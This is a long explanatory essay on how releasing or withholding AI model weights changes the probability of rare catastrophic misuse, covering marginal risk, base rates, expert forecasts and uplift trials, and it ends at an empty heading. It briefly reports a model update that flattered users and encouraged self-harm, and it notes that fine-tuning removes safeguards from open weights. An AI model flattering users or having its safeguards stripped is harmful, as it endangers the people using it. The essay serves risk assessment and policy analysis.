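# How releasing or withholding an AI capability changes the probability of rare misuse

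## What is being compared when a model is released or withheld

A large AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. After training a model, a developer therefore has to decide who may download the weights, who may only send requests to the model, and who gets no access.

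Most use of AI models is harmless. But a model that helps a biologist work out why an experiment failed could also help someone make a biological weapon, and a model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as the people who fix those flaws. An attack that starts an epidemic or cripples a country's electricity supply is very unlikely in any one year but would do enormous harm. Developers and governments want to know how much a decision about access changes the probability of such an attack. To estimate this small change in a small probability, they first have to decide which two situations to compare.

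### The range of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, places the options for releasing a model on a spectrum. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. A developer can also let people use the model through an application or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Some APIs let customers fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. The developer keeps the weights in all these arrangements. An open-weight release, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, puts the weights on the internet for anyone to download, run and modify. A few developers also publish the training data and code.

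The idea of a spectrum predates these examples, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces it to Irene Solaiman and Toby Shevlane. Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Under Shevlane's "structured access", the developer offers a capability only through an interface where it can enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut users off. One model can sit at two points on the spectrum at once. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

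A model's position in the range can also change. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai judged its GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. "Withholding" covers every position short of publishing the weights: internal use, access for vetted users, or a monitored service for everyone.

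Open release differs from all of these in what the developer can do afterwards, partly because users can remove the safeguards. Filters that screen requests and answers sit outside the model, so a person who runs the model on their own machine can leave them off. A model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests is in the weights, but further training can undo it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning will defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make the work burdensome. Not every attacker has to do that work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. They add that running and retraining the largest models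 still takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so for now mostly well-resourced groups can modify them.

The developer also loses sight of how people use the model. A company that hosts its own model can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. It can do none of this for a copy on somebody else's computer. (A hospital may want an open model for exactly that reason, since patient records need never leave the building.)

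Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish them later. Casper and colleagues contrast two decisions by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could do nothing comparable for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that now has more than three million downloads a month.

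### Released, compared with what?

Take a definite event and a definite period, say at least one successful attack of a given kind within a year. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two probabilities:

change in risk = P(event if the weights are published) − P(event if the weights are withheld)

Only one of the two situations will happen, so nobody can observe the difference in risk directly. Defenders can also download an open model, and if it helps them enough, releasing it lowers the risk.

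The second probability causes more trouble than one might expect, because "withheld" can describe quite different worlds.

One possible baseline is a world without the model, where attackers rely on search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. Much of the quantitative work uses this baseline. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) defines the uplift from an AI assistant as the risk with the assistant deployed minus the risk with no assistant. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, likewise start from attackers who use little or no AI. This is a sensible way to find out whether AI has made the world more dangerous, but it doesn't measure what publishing the weights would add, because the model exists whether or not its developer publishes it.

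Open release can also be compared with a world in which the developer offers the model as a safeguarded service. Opening the weights gives attackers little extra help if they can easily bypass the service's safeguards, but may give them much more if they can't. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with a multiplier for the release condition. Harm under public API access is set to 1, vetted access is below 1, and open weights can be above 1. These values are the authors' assumptions. According to the paper, nobody has yet measured how much real safeguards reduce an attacker's access.

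Finally, similar open models may already be available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models several months behind the best closed ones. If one developer turns an attacker away, the attacker can download a slightly older model from another, so the comparison between releasing and withholding a model changes as open models improve.

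Companies do not agree on what to compare a model against when measuring the harm it adds. Anterola and colleagues looked at the cybersecurity thresholds at which leading developers promise extra precautions. Google DeepMind measured added harm against a world "without generative AI", while neither of OpenAI's two thresholds specified a comparison. Two companies could agree on the facts about a model and still publish very different figures because they used different comparisons.

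The marginal risk of releasing a model is how much the release raises the probability of misuse above what it would be if the developer withheld the model. That baseline has to account for any service the developer would offer instead and any open models already in circulation. A known weakness of this measure is that each release in a series can add an acceptable amount of risk on top of what earlier releases have already added. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that these increments can compound into a substantial rise.

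### The marginal-risk framework

The term comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They thought the dispute over open models was so heated partly because researchers were examining different pieces of the problem. They proposed six steps, adapted from threat modeling in computer security, for showing that open models make a particular misuse worse.

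1. Identify the threat: the kind of misuse, how an attacker would carry it out, and who the attacker is. A lone hacker and a state have very different resources.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse society already faces without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, technical and legal. Email filters, for instance, catch phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.
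4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds nothing here. One that lets an amateur do what used to take an expert does.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the new risk, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve and how cheap they will be to run.

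At the fourth step, an analyst may use either the status quo or a restricted release through an API as the baseline for open release. An analyst who chooses the API baseline must examine how well the API's safeguards work and may not assume that a closed model is safe.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They rated the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model this way. They rated it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, the models ran on a phone or a laptop, and victims had already come forward.

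Kapoor and colleagues then assessed seven published studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Only a 2023 study by Thiel and colleagues, on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse, covered every step. The study closest to rare catastrophe, by Gopal and colleagues, was about untrained people obtaining and making pandemic pathogens. It identified the threat clearly but did not explain how such a person might get there without a model, or compare the model's help with what is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be sound but cannot show by itself that open models have increased the risk. By the same reasoning, such a study cannot rule out an increase.

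The framework's steps have lasted better than some of its verdicts. A low rating for the discovery of software flaws was reasonable in early 2024, but Z.ai later delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of that ability. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right standard for judging openness, but in November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. The framework was also never a complete rule for release, because it provides no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk and covers only the kinds of misuse that someone has thought of.

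### Attempts, success and a running example

The existing risk and the marginal risk both call for numbers, and the simplest model that supplies them has two inputs:

expected events per year = attempts per year × chance of success per attempt

probability of at least one event in a year = 1 − exp(−expected events)

The second line follows from the first if the attempts are independent. When each of N attempts has a small chance p of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^N, which is approximately exp(−Np), so the chance of at least one success is about 1 − exp(−Np). Independence is a simplification, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* acknowledges of its own model. If attackers all get stuck at the same point and one discovery lets them all get past it, successes come in clusters, and the chance of at least one in a given year is lower than the formula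 gives.

In an example with invented figures, 50 groups a year attempt a catastrophic attack, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of succeeding with the tools it already has. If a developer publishes the weights of a particular model, each group's chance rises to 5 in 50,000.

| | Weights withheld | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1 in 50,000 | 5 in 50,000 |
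| Expected events per year | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Probability of at least one event in a year | about 0.1% | about 0.5% |
| Odds of at least one event in a year | 1 to 999.5 | 1 to 199.5 |

The base rate is the yearly probability without the release, here 0.1%. Uplift is how much the model improves an attacker's chance of success, here from 1 in 50,000 to 5 in 50,000. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and are almost equal to its probability when the event is rare. The risk ratio is the probability with the release divided by the probability without it, here 4.99. The odds ratio divides the odds in the same way, giving 5.01. The survival ratio, about 0.996, compares the probabilities that the event does not happen. The difference between the two probabilities is 0.4 percentage points. "Five times as likely" and "0.4 points more likely"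 are both correct, but they leave different impressions. The length of the period also matters, because nobody can undo a release. If nothing else changed for ten years, the probability over the decade would be about 1% without the release and 4.9% with it.

Besides changing the chance that an attack succeeds, a release may change how many people try. Murray and colleagues call a rise in the success of attacks "efficacy uplift" and a rise in their number "volume uplift". They built nine models of cyberattack, each with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success, and the damage. No single factor drove the increase in risk across all nine. They present these results as tentative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also had incident data and case studies to build on, whereas records of attempted mass killings are much thinner.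 *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) splits the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity, and expresses less confidence about changes in the attempt rate than in the success rate.

In the example, a release that doubled the attempts to 100 and gave every attacker the higher chance would produce 0.01 expected events a year, ten times the original figure. But the people a new tool draws in are probably less able than those who would have tried anyway. If the 50 newcomers each had only a 1 in 50,000 chance, even with the model, they would add 0.001, for a total of 0.006. Multiplying total attempts by one average chance can therefore give a badly wrong estimate, and it is safer to calculate each group separately and add the results.

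The estimated effect of a release depends heavily on what it is compared with. With the same 50 attempts and a 5 in 50,000 chance after release, the release multiplies the yearly probability by about ten if attackers with no AI would have had a 0.5 in 50,000 chance. If another company's open model had already raised that chance to 4 in 50,000, the risk ratio is only about 1.25, and the release adds a tenth of a percentage point.

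## Finding a base rate for an event that has rarely or never happened

The running example assumes that, without the release, the attack has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. A real decision requires estimating that chance, but the worst attacks have few or no precedents. Analysts can count any similar events, ask experts, or describe hypothetical attacks and estimate how likely each one is, as an insurer would.

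### Counting similar events

The simplest base rate is the number of past events divided by the number of years in which they could have happened. Most of the judgment goes into choosing the reference class, the past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to the one in question. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites 14 cases in the 20th century in which terrorists took an interest in biological weapons. In eight of those cases, the terrorists acquired one. Counting interest gives 0.14 cases a year, counting acquisition gives 0.08, and counting epidemics that terrorists started gives zero.

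A wider reference class supplies more cases, but they are less alike. To estimate how often a capable attacker gets past practical obstacles such as detection, Righetti also used a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of the 581 attempts, 263 (45%) succeeded. The rate was 26% for individuals, 20% for biological weapons, and 21% for individuals seeking biological weapons. Righetti settled on about 20%, while warning that such databases probably miss more failures than successes. The narrowest class isn't automatically the best, because its ten successes in 48 attempts are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 34%.

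When the class contains no events at all, dividing gives zero, and nobody should conclude from a short quiet record that an attack is impossible. The rule of three gives an upper bound instead. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p at which so long a quiet run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

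If an event has not happened in n years, the 95% upper bound on its annual probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 6% after 50 years without an event and 3% after 100. A bound of 0.1% would require 3,000 years. Which years to count is also debatable. If small groups could not have carried out the attack until 25 years ago, only those 25 years count, and the bound is 12%.

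An upper bound is not a best guess. To get one, a Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, an estimate made before looking at the record, and lets the record move it. One can express the prior as a number of imaginary events in a number of imaginary years, and then add the real ones:

estimate = (imaginary events + observed events) / (imaginary years + observed years)

A traditional prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, is equivalent to adding two imaginary years with one event to the record. After 50 real years with no event, the estimate is 1/52, or 1.9% a year. Another standard prior adds half an event in one imaginary year, which gives 0.5/51, or 1.0%. An analyst who already thought the event very unlikely might start from one event in 1,000 years and end at 1/1,050, or 0.095%. These estimates all use the same 50 years of data, yet the highest is 20 times the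 lowest, and one more year without an event would barely change any of them. The record is good evidence against a rate of 10% a year but gives very little help in choosing between 1% and 0.1%.

Splitting the event into steps can help, because some steps have data even when the whole event has none. Righetti did this for epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people and are started deliberately by one to five people without direction from a state or a terrorist organization. The model multiplies the number of people with suitable education and money by the share who could make a virus, the share of those who would get past the practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that the attack turns into an epidemic. Official statistics cover the first factor fairly well. The others rest on case studies, interviews, surveys and some distant analogies. For example, as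 a check on how long attackers persevere, Righetti looked at how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

The resulting estimate was 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median of 0.1% and a range from 0.01% to 1%. Multiplying the average success rates for each step would make the estimate too low, because someone who manages the hardest technical step is probably unusually able or persistent, and therefore more likely than the average person to manage the rest. Righetti adjusted the later success rates upward by judgment to account for this.

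### Asking experts

Much of that model already depends on opinion, and researchers can also ask people to estimate the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, did so in what it describes as the largest study of expert views on AI and biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They also recruited 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then did so again under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

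| What the experts assumed | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on the sale of genetic material | 0.4% |

The last line is the most relevant to open release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts made this forecast on the assumption that frontier models had to be proprietary, with closed weights and protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), and that major economies required companies selling synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% reflects all these measures together,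 so it can't be read as the value of withholding weights.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. But the institute, working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts had stuck to their conditional forecasts, this result should have raised their 2028 estimate from 0.3% most of the way to 1.5%.

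The institute surveyed a second panel several months later and found no such jump. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The panel's median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that included $1 trillion in damage as an alternative to 100,000 deaths. The panels were different, and some members of the second may not have known of o3's result. People may also discount a test once a model has passed it. If so, a forecast of the form "if AI can do this, the risk is 1.5%" is a poor guide to what the same people will believe when AI can do it.

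The panel then learned that access to AI had given novices no measurable advantage in a laboratory trial. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them unchanged and nine raised them. The median forecast in the 2026 update was 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters gave a median of 0.7%.

The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In the first round, the middle half of the second panel's forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The spread narrowed considerably in the second round, but by then the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may be conformity. Skill at predicting the trial didn't resolve the disagreement either. The median forecast of the 15 most accurate people went from 0.18% to 0.10%, only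 somewhat lower than the rest.

The forecasts are also not quite base rates for misuse. Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks, along with deliberate ones. Righetti's 0.15% covers only deliberate attacks by very small groups, but uses a lower death threshold. The two figures therefore measure different things, even though they are close. Estimating the probability of deliberate misuse would require removing the accidents from the panel's 0.3%, and an analyst can't do that from the published medians.

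### Writing scenarios and pricing them

An expert who gives a single figure for "a human-caused epidemic" may be thinking of only one or two ways to cause it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, regard this as the main weakness of current work on AI catastrophe, because analysts cannot assign a probability to an event nobody has described. They propose that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes and a separate group estimate how likely and costly each would be.

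Their model is an exercise in American terrorism insurance, in which the government sends insurers a precise description of an attack that has never happened, such as a radioactive car bomb in a named city, and asks for their probable losses. That exercise mainly concerns losses. Carpenter and colleagues would ask for a probability as well, in a repeating cycle:

1. An agency writes one catastrophe scenario, with the sequence of events and the points at which someone could have stopped it.
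2. Experienced underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimate its probability over a given period and the losses if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for any real events that occur.
4. The agency combines the imagined and observed risks into one estimate.
5. It publishes the scenario and the estimate.
6. It writes a new scenario and starts again.

Insurers calculate expected yearly loss by multiplying an event's frequency by its average severity. Frequency based on past records is the number of events divided by the years of observation, so it is zero if nothing has happened. To fill that gap, underwriters estimate the chances of imagined scenarios. Suppose, with invented figures, that they give three scenarios yearly chances of 0.05%, 0.03% and 0.02%. If the scenarios don't overlap, together they contribute about 0.1% a year. An analyst who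 relied on history and casually noticed only half of this risk would estimate 0.05%.

The best part of the proposal is that it separates writing scenarios from estimating their frequency. A vivid story tends to seem likely, and its writer is badly placed to judge whether it is. Underwriters with no stake in the story can give it a frequency close to zero. But if they share the writers' anxiety, the process will produce an inflated estimate that looks official. Carpenter and colleagues show that one such error does the most damage in the early rounds, when there are few other scenarios to dilute it.

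The paper's mathematical results are weaker than they may appear. It proves that an analyst who ignores the scenarios will underestimate the risk, but it measures the shortfall against the estimate from its own process. The proof therefore shows only that leaving out scenarios gives a lower number. Whether the higher number is more accurate depends on the underwriters' judgment, which they cannot check without a real catastrophe. The paper acknowledges this, along with the danger that writers will favor dramatic events and that malicious people will learn from the published stories. The proposal has not yet been tested on AI scenarios.

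### Whether governments should use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only with past frequencies, a reliable theory, or personal judgment. Past frequencies work for car accidents. Theory works for catastrophic asteroid impacts, because physicists know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Personal judgment requires the skeptic to trust the forecaster's record. For human extinction caused by AI, they say, there is no reference class and no theory, so only judgment remains, and judgments differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster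 put it at 0.38%.

They also argue that track records cannot show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good except for never going below 1%. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart on a common scoring rule. That figure assumes that the two forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, a similar calculation gives about 100,000 forecasts, of which about 1,000 would concern events with a true probability below 1%. That is still well beyond the record of any panel on catastrophic attacks.

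Narayanan and Kapoor's last point is that legitimacy requires a government that restricts people's freedom to give them a justification they could reasonably accept. They cite limits on open AI models as an example of a policy that would need such a justification, but say that forecasts may still be useful to companies.

The argument about reference classes applies less to biological and cyber attacks. Terrorists have tried to obtain biological weapons, hackers attack infrastructure, and researchers can test in a laboratory how much an AI model helps a novice. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. The argument about track records applies almost in full, since a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of ten about an attack with a yearly chance of 0.1% and never find out. Step-by-step models also depend on judgment. Righetti notes that two specialists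 on nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached vastly different conclusions with similar models.

The usual reply is that any decision to release or withhold a capability implies an estimate, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth $2 billion a year, and the attack would do $1 trillion of damage. A developer that weighs the two and releases is acting as if the release adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack, while one that withholds is acting as if it adds more. A reader commenting on the essay made the related point that if the risk is unknowable, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

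I find no good answer to this for a developer, which must do one thing or the other.

The reply is weaker against the argument about legitimacy, because a government needs reasons it can give to the people it restricts, and an implied bet is not a reason. The bet also requires the developer to believe only that the added risk is above or below a threshold of 0.2 points, which is much easier than believing in a particular figure.

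### Belief, plausibility and ranges

A single probability doesn't separate chance from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates this with a six-sided die that has only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Going by the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the "Belief" in a star, or the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so its "Plausibility", or how much the evidence against it leaves open, is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

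An expert can describe a catastrophe in the same way, with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Lohn works through the case of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If each is certain of the opposite for the rest, their numbers are (0.15, 0.85, 0) and (0.20, 0.80, 0). Multiplying across gives three results:

- both expect catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
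- both expect none: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3% and Plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. The results would also change if the experts meant something else by their remaining 85% and 80%.

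| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

So the same two opening figures can support a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. That range is a good reason to ask experts what they mean, and Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The case for the combination rules is weaker, since Lohn concedes that they can give strange and varied results. Both rules also assume that the experts bring independent evidence, but biosecurity experts have mostly read the same papers. For an attack without precedent, Plausibility will often be close to 100%,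 which reflects how little is known but gives a developer little help in deciding whether to release a capability.

A plain range is the more familiar remedy, and it is enough when every value in it leads to the same decision. With a threshold of 0.2 points, a developer whose estimates of the added risk run from 0.01 to 0.1 points doesn't need to know which is right. When the range straddles the threshold, anyone comparing expected costs and benefits needs a single number, which should be the mean of the range. The mean can be well above the median. If Righetti's range of 0.02% to 1.4% is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about 0.35% a year, more than twice the median of 0.15%. The mean can also exceed the median when experts' estimates are pooled. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean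 of 16.2% among 1,321 AI researchers, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The mean therefore depends heavily on the highest values, which usually have the least evidence behind them. A wider range cannot correct a bias that the whole panel shares, and it gives no weight to a kind of attack that none of them has imagined.

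## Measuring how much a model helps an attacker

In the running example, publishing the weights raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 50,000 to 5 in 50,000. Nobody can measure such a change directly. Even if the experiment were legal and safe, it would take hundreds of thousands of attempts to tell the two rates apart. Researchers instead give people a safer task that requires some of the same skills, measure how much a model helps with it, and infer how much the model would help with an attack. They have become fairly good at measuring help with the task, but that inference is still weak.

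### The controlled trial

In a controlled uplift trial, researchers recruit people with comparable skills and randomly assign them to two groups. One group may use the model, while the control group has only ordinary tools such as web search. Both attempt the same task, and ideally the graders don't know who had the model. Random assignment ensures that talent and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

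A trial needs a control group because novices with an internet connection can do more than experts tend to assume. In the largest laboratory trial so far, 55% of novices with internet access but no AI models kept human cells alive and growing, a skill that scientists usually learn from a mentor. Among those who also had AI models, 69% did. Without the control group, researchers might have credited the models with the whole 69%.

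Some early claims about AI and biological weapons rested on studies without a control group. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) review the earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They note that a much-cited classroom exercise from 2023, in which chatbots gave non-scientists information with possible uses in weapons, had no control group. The study by Gopal and colleagues on open models and pandemic pathogens also lacked one. Neither study could show that people would have failed to find the same information elsewhere, so they did not establish that open models put such weapons within an amateur's reach.

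Two trials reported in 2024 included control groups. The research organization RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack on paper, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. According to Gupta and colleagues, OpenAI found at most a mild benefit, which was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. These trials are now mainly of historical interest, since the models RAND tested dated from summer 2023.

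### Results from the laboratory

A written plan doesn't show whether someone has the skill to carry it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested that skill in ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. The task, making bacteria produce a harmless protein, took three days.

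On the first attempt, one of the five people in the control group finished the task, compared with three of the five who had the model. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the control group and four in the model group, and a final chemical test found the protein in samples from two people in the control group and three in the model group. If chance alone decided which four people finished on the first attempt, the split would favor the model group at least this strongly about a quarter of the time. The task was also too easy, since most people in the control group eventually finished it, and staff helped anyone who was stuck.

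Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus more on how a model helps and less on statistical significance. That is good advice for someone designing safeguards. For instance, they noticed that an earlier version of the AI system kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. The advice is less useful to someone deciding whether to release a model, who needs to know the size of the effect.

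The research group Active Site tried to measure that size in the summer of 2025, in the laboratory trial whose result led some of the forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's second panel to lower their estimates. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks modeled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

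Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.24 to 2.62.

The secondary results favored the AI group. Among people who succeeded at growing cells, those with AI did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight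 than the main measure. Still, the results as a whole fit modest help from AI better than no help.

The records of what participants did suggest why the models helped only modestly. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for a task that involved assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because watching someone handle a dish of cells teaches things that text doesn't. Heavy users of the models did no better than light users. Over the eight weeks, the AI group lost some confidence in the models, while the control group grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

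### Why written tests show larger effects

Novices have gained far more on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI models from mid-2025 raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

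| Task | With ordinary tools | With AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: finishing on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Hong and colleagues: all three core laboratory tasks | 5 of 76 | 4 of 77 | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues: growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues: all task sets together | about 5% | over 17% | about 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues: troubleshooting in virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
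| Zhang and colleagues: a virology design task with the key paper supplied | 58% | 53% | 0.92 |

Part of the disagreement comes from reading an odds ratio as a ratio of accuracies. The headline result of Zhang and colleagues is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure in those terms. But 4.16 is the odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4, because at a probability of 17% the odds of an event are noticeably larger than the probability.

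Scoring also affects the ratio between results with AI and results without it. In several of these tests, a question has between four and ten statements, and a person gets credit only for picking every true one and no false ones. Guessing almost never works, so the control group scores close to zero and the ratio can be large. By contrast, growing cells had a success rate of 55% without AI, so no tool could have multiplied that rate by more than about 1.8.

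In the task in the table's last row, both groups received the scientific paper the problem was based on, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. The comparison is flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer. But the result is consistent with the idea that the models mostly helped people find and apply knowledge, which makes up most of a written test and a smaller part of laboratory work.

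Testing a model on its own measures its help to an attacker less directly than testing people who use it. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than novices with their help, for example 49% against 25% on a test of molecular biology, so much of a model's knowledge never reaches its user. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxin-like proteins and measured how often the output passed a series of computer checks. Pass rates ranged from zero to 50.7%. They warn that passing is not evidence that a protein could be made or would harm anyone.

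Such tests are still informative when a model does badly, because a model that knows less than an expert probably can't replace one. But models increasingly outscore experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, compares 13 open models on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. They all scored between 48% and 61%, while the reference score for human experts was 31%. One of the researchers behind the Active Site trial argues, in reflections published by the AI evaluation organization METR (2026), that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk because models now beat experts on most of them.

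### How large a trial has to be

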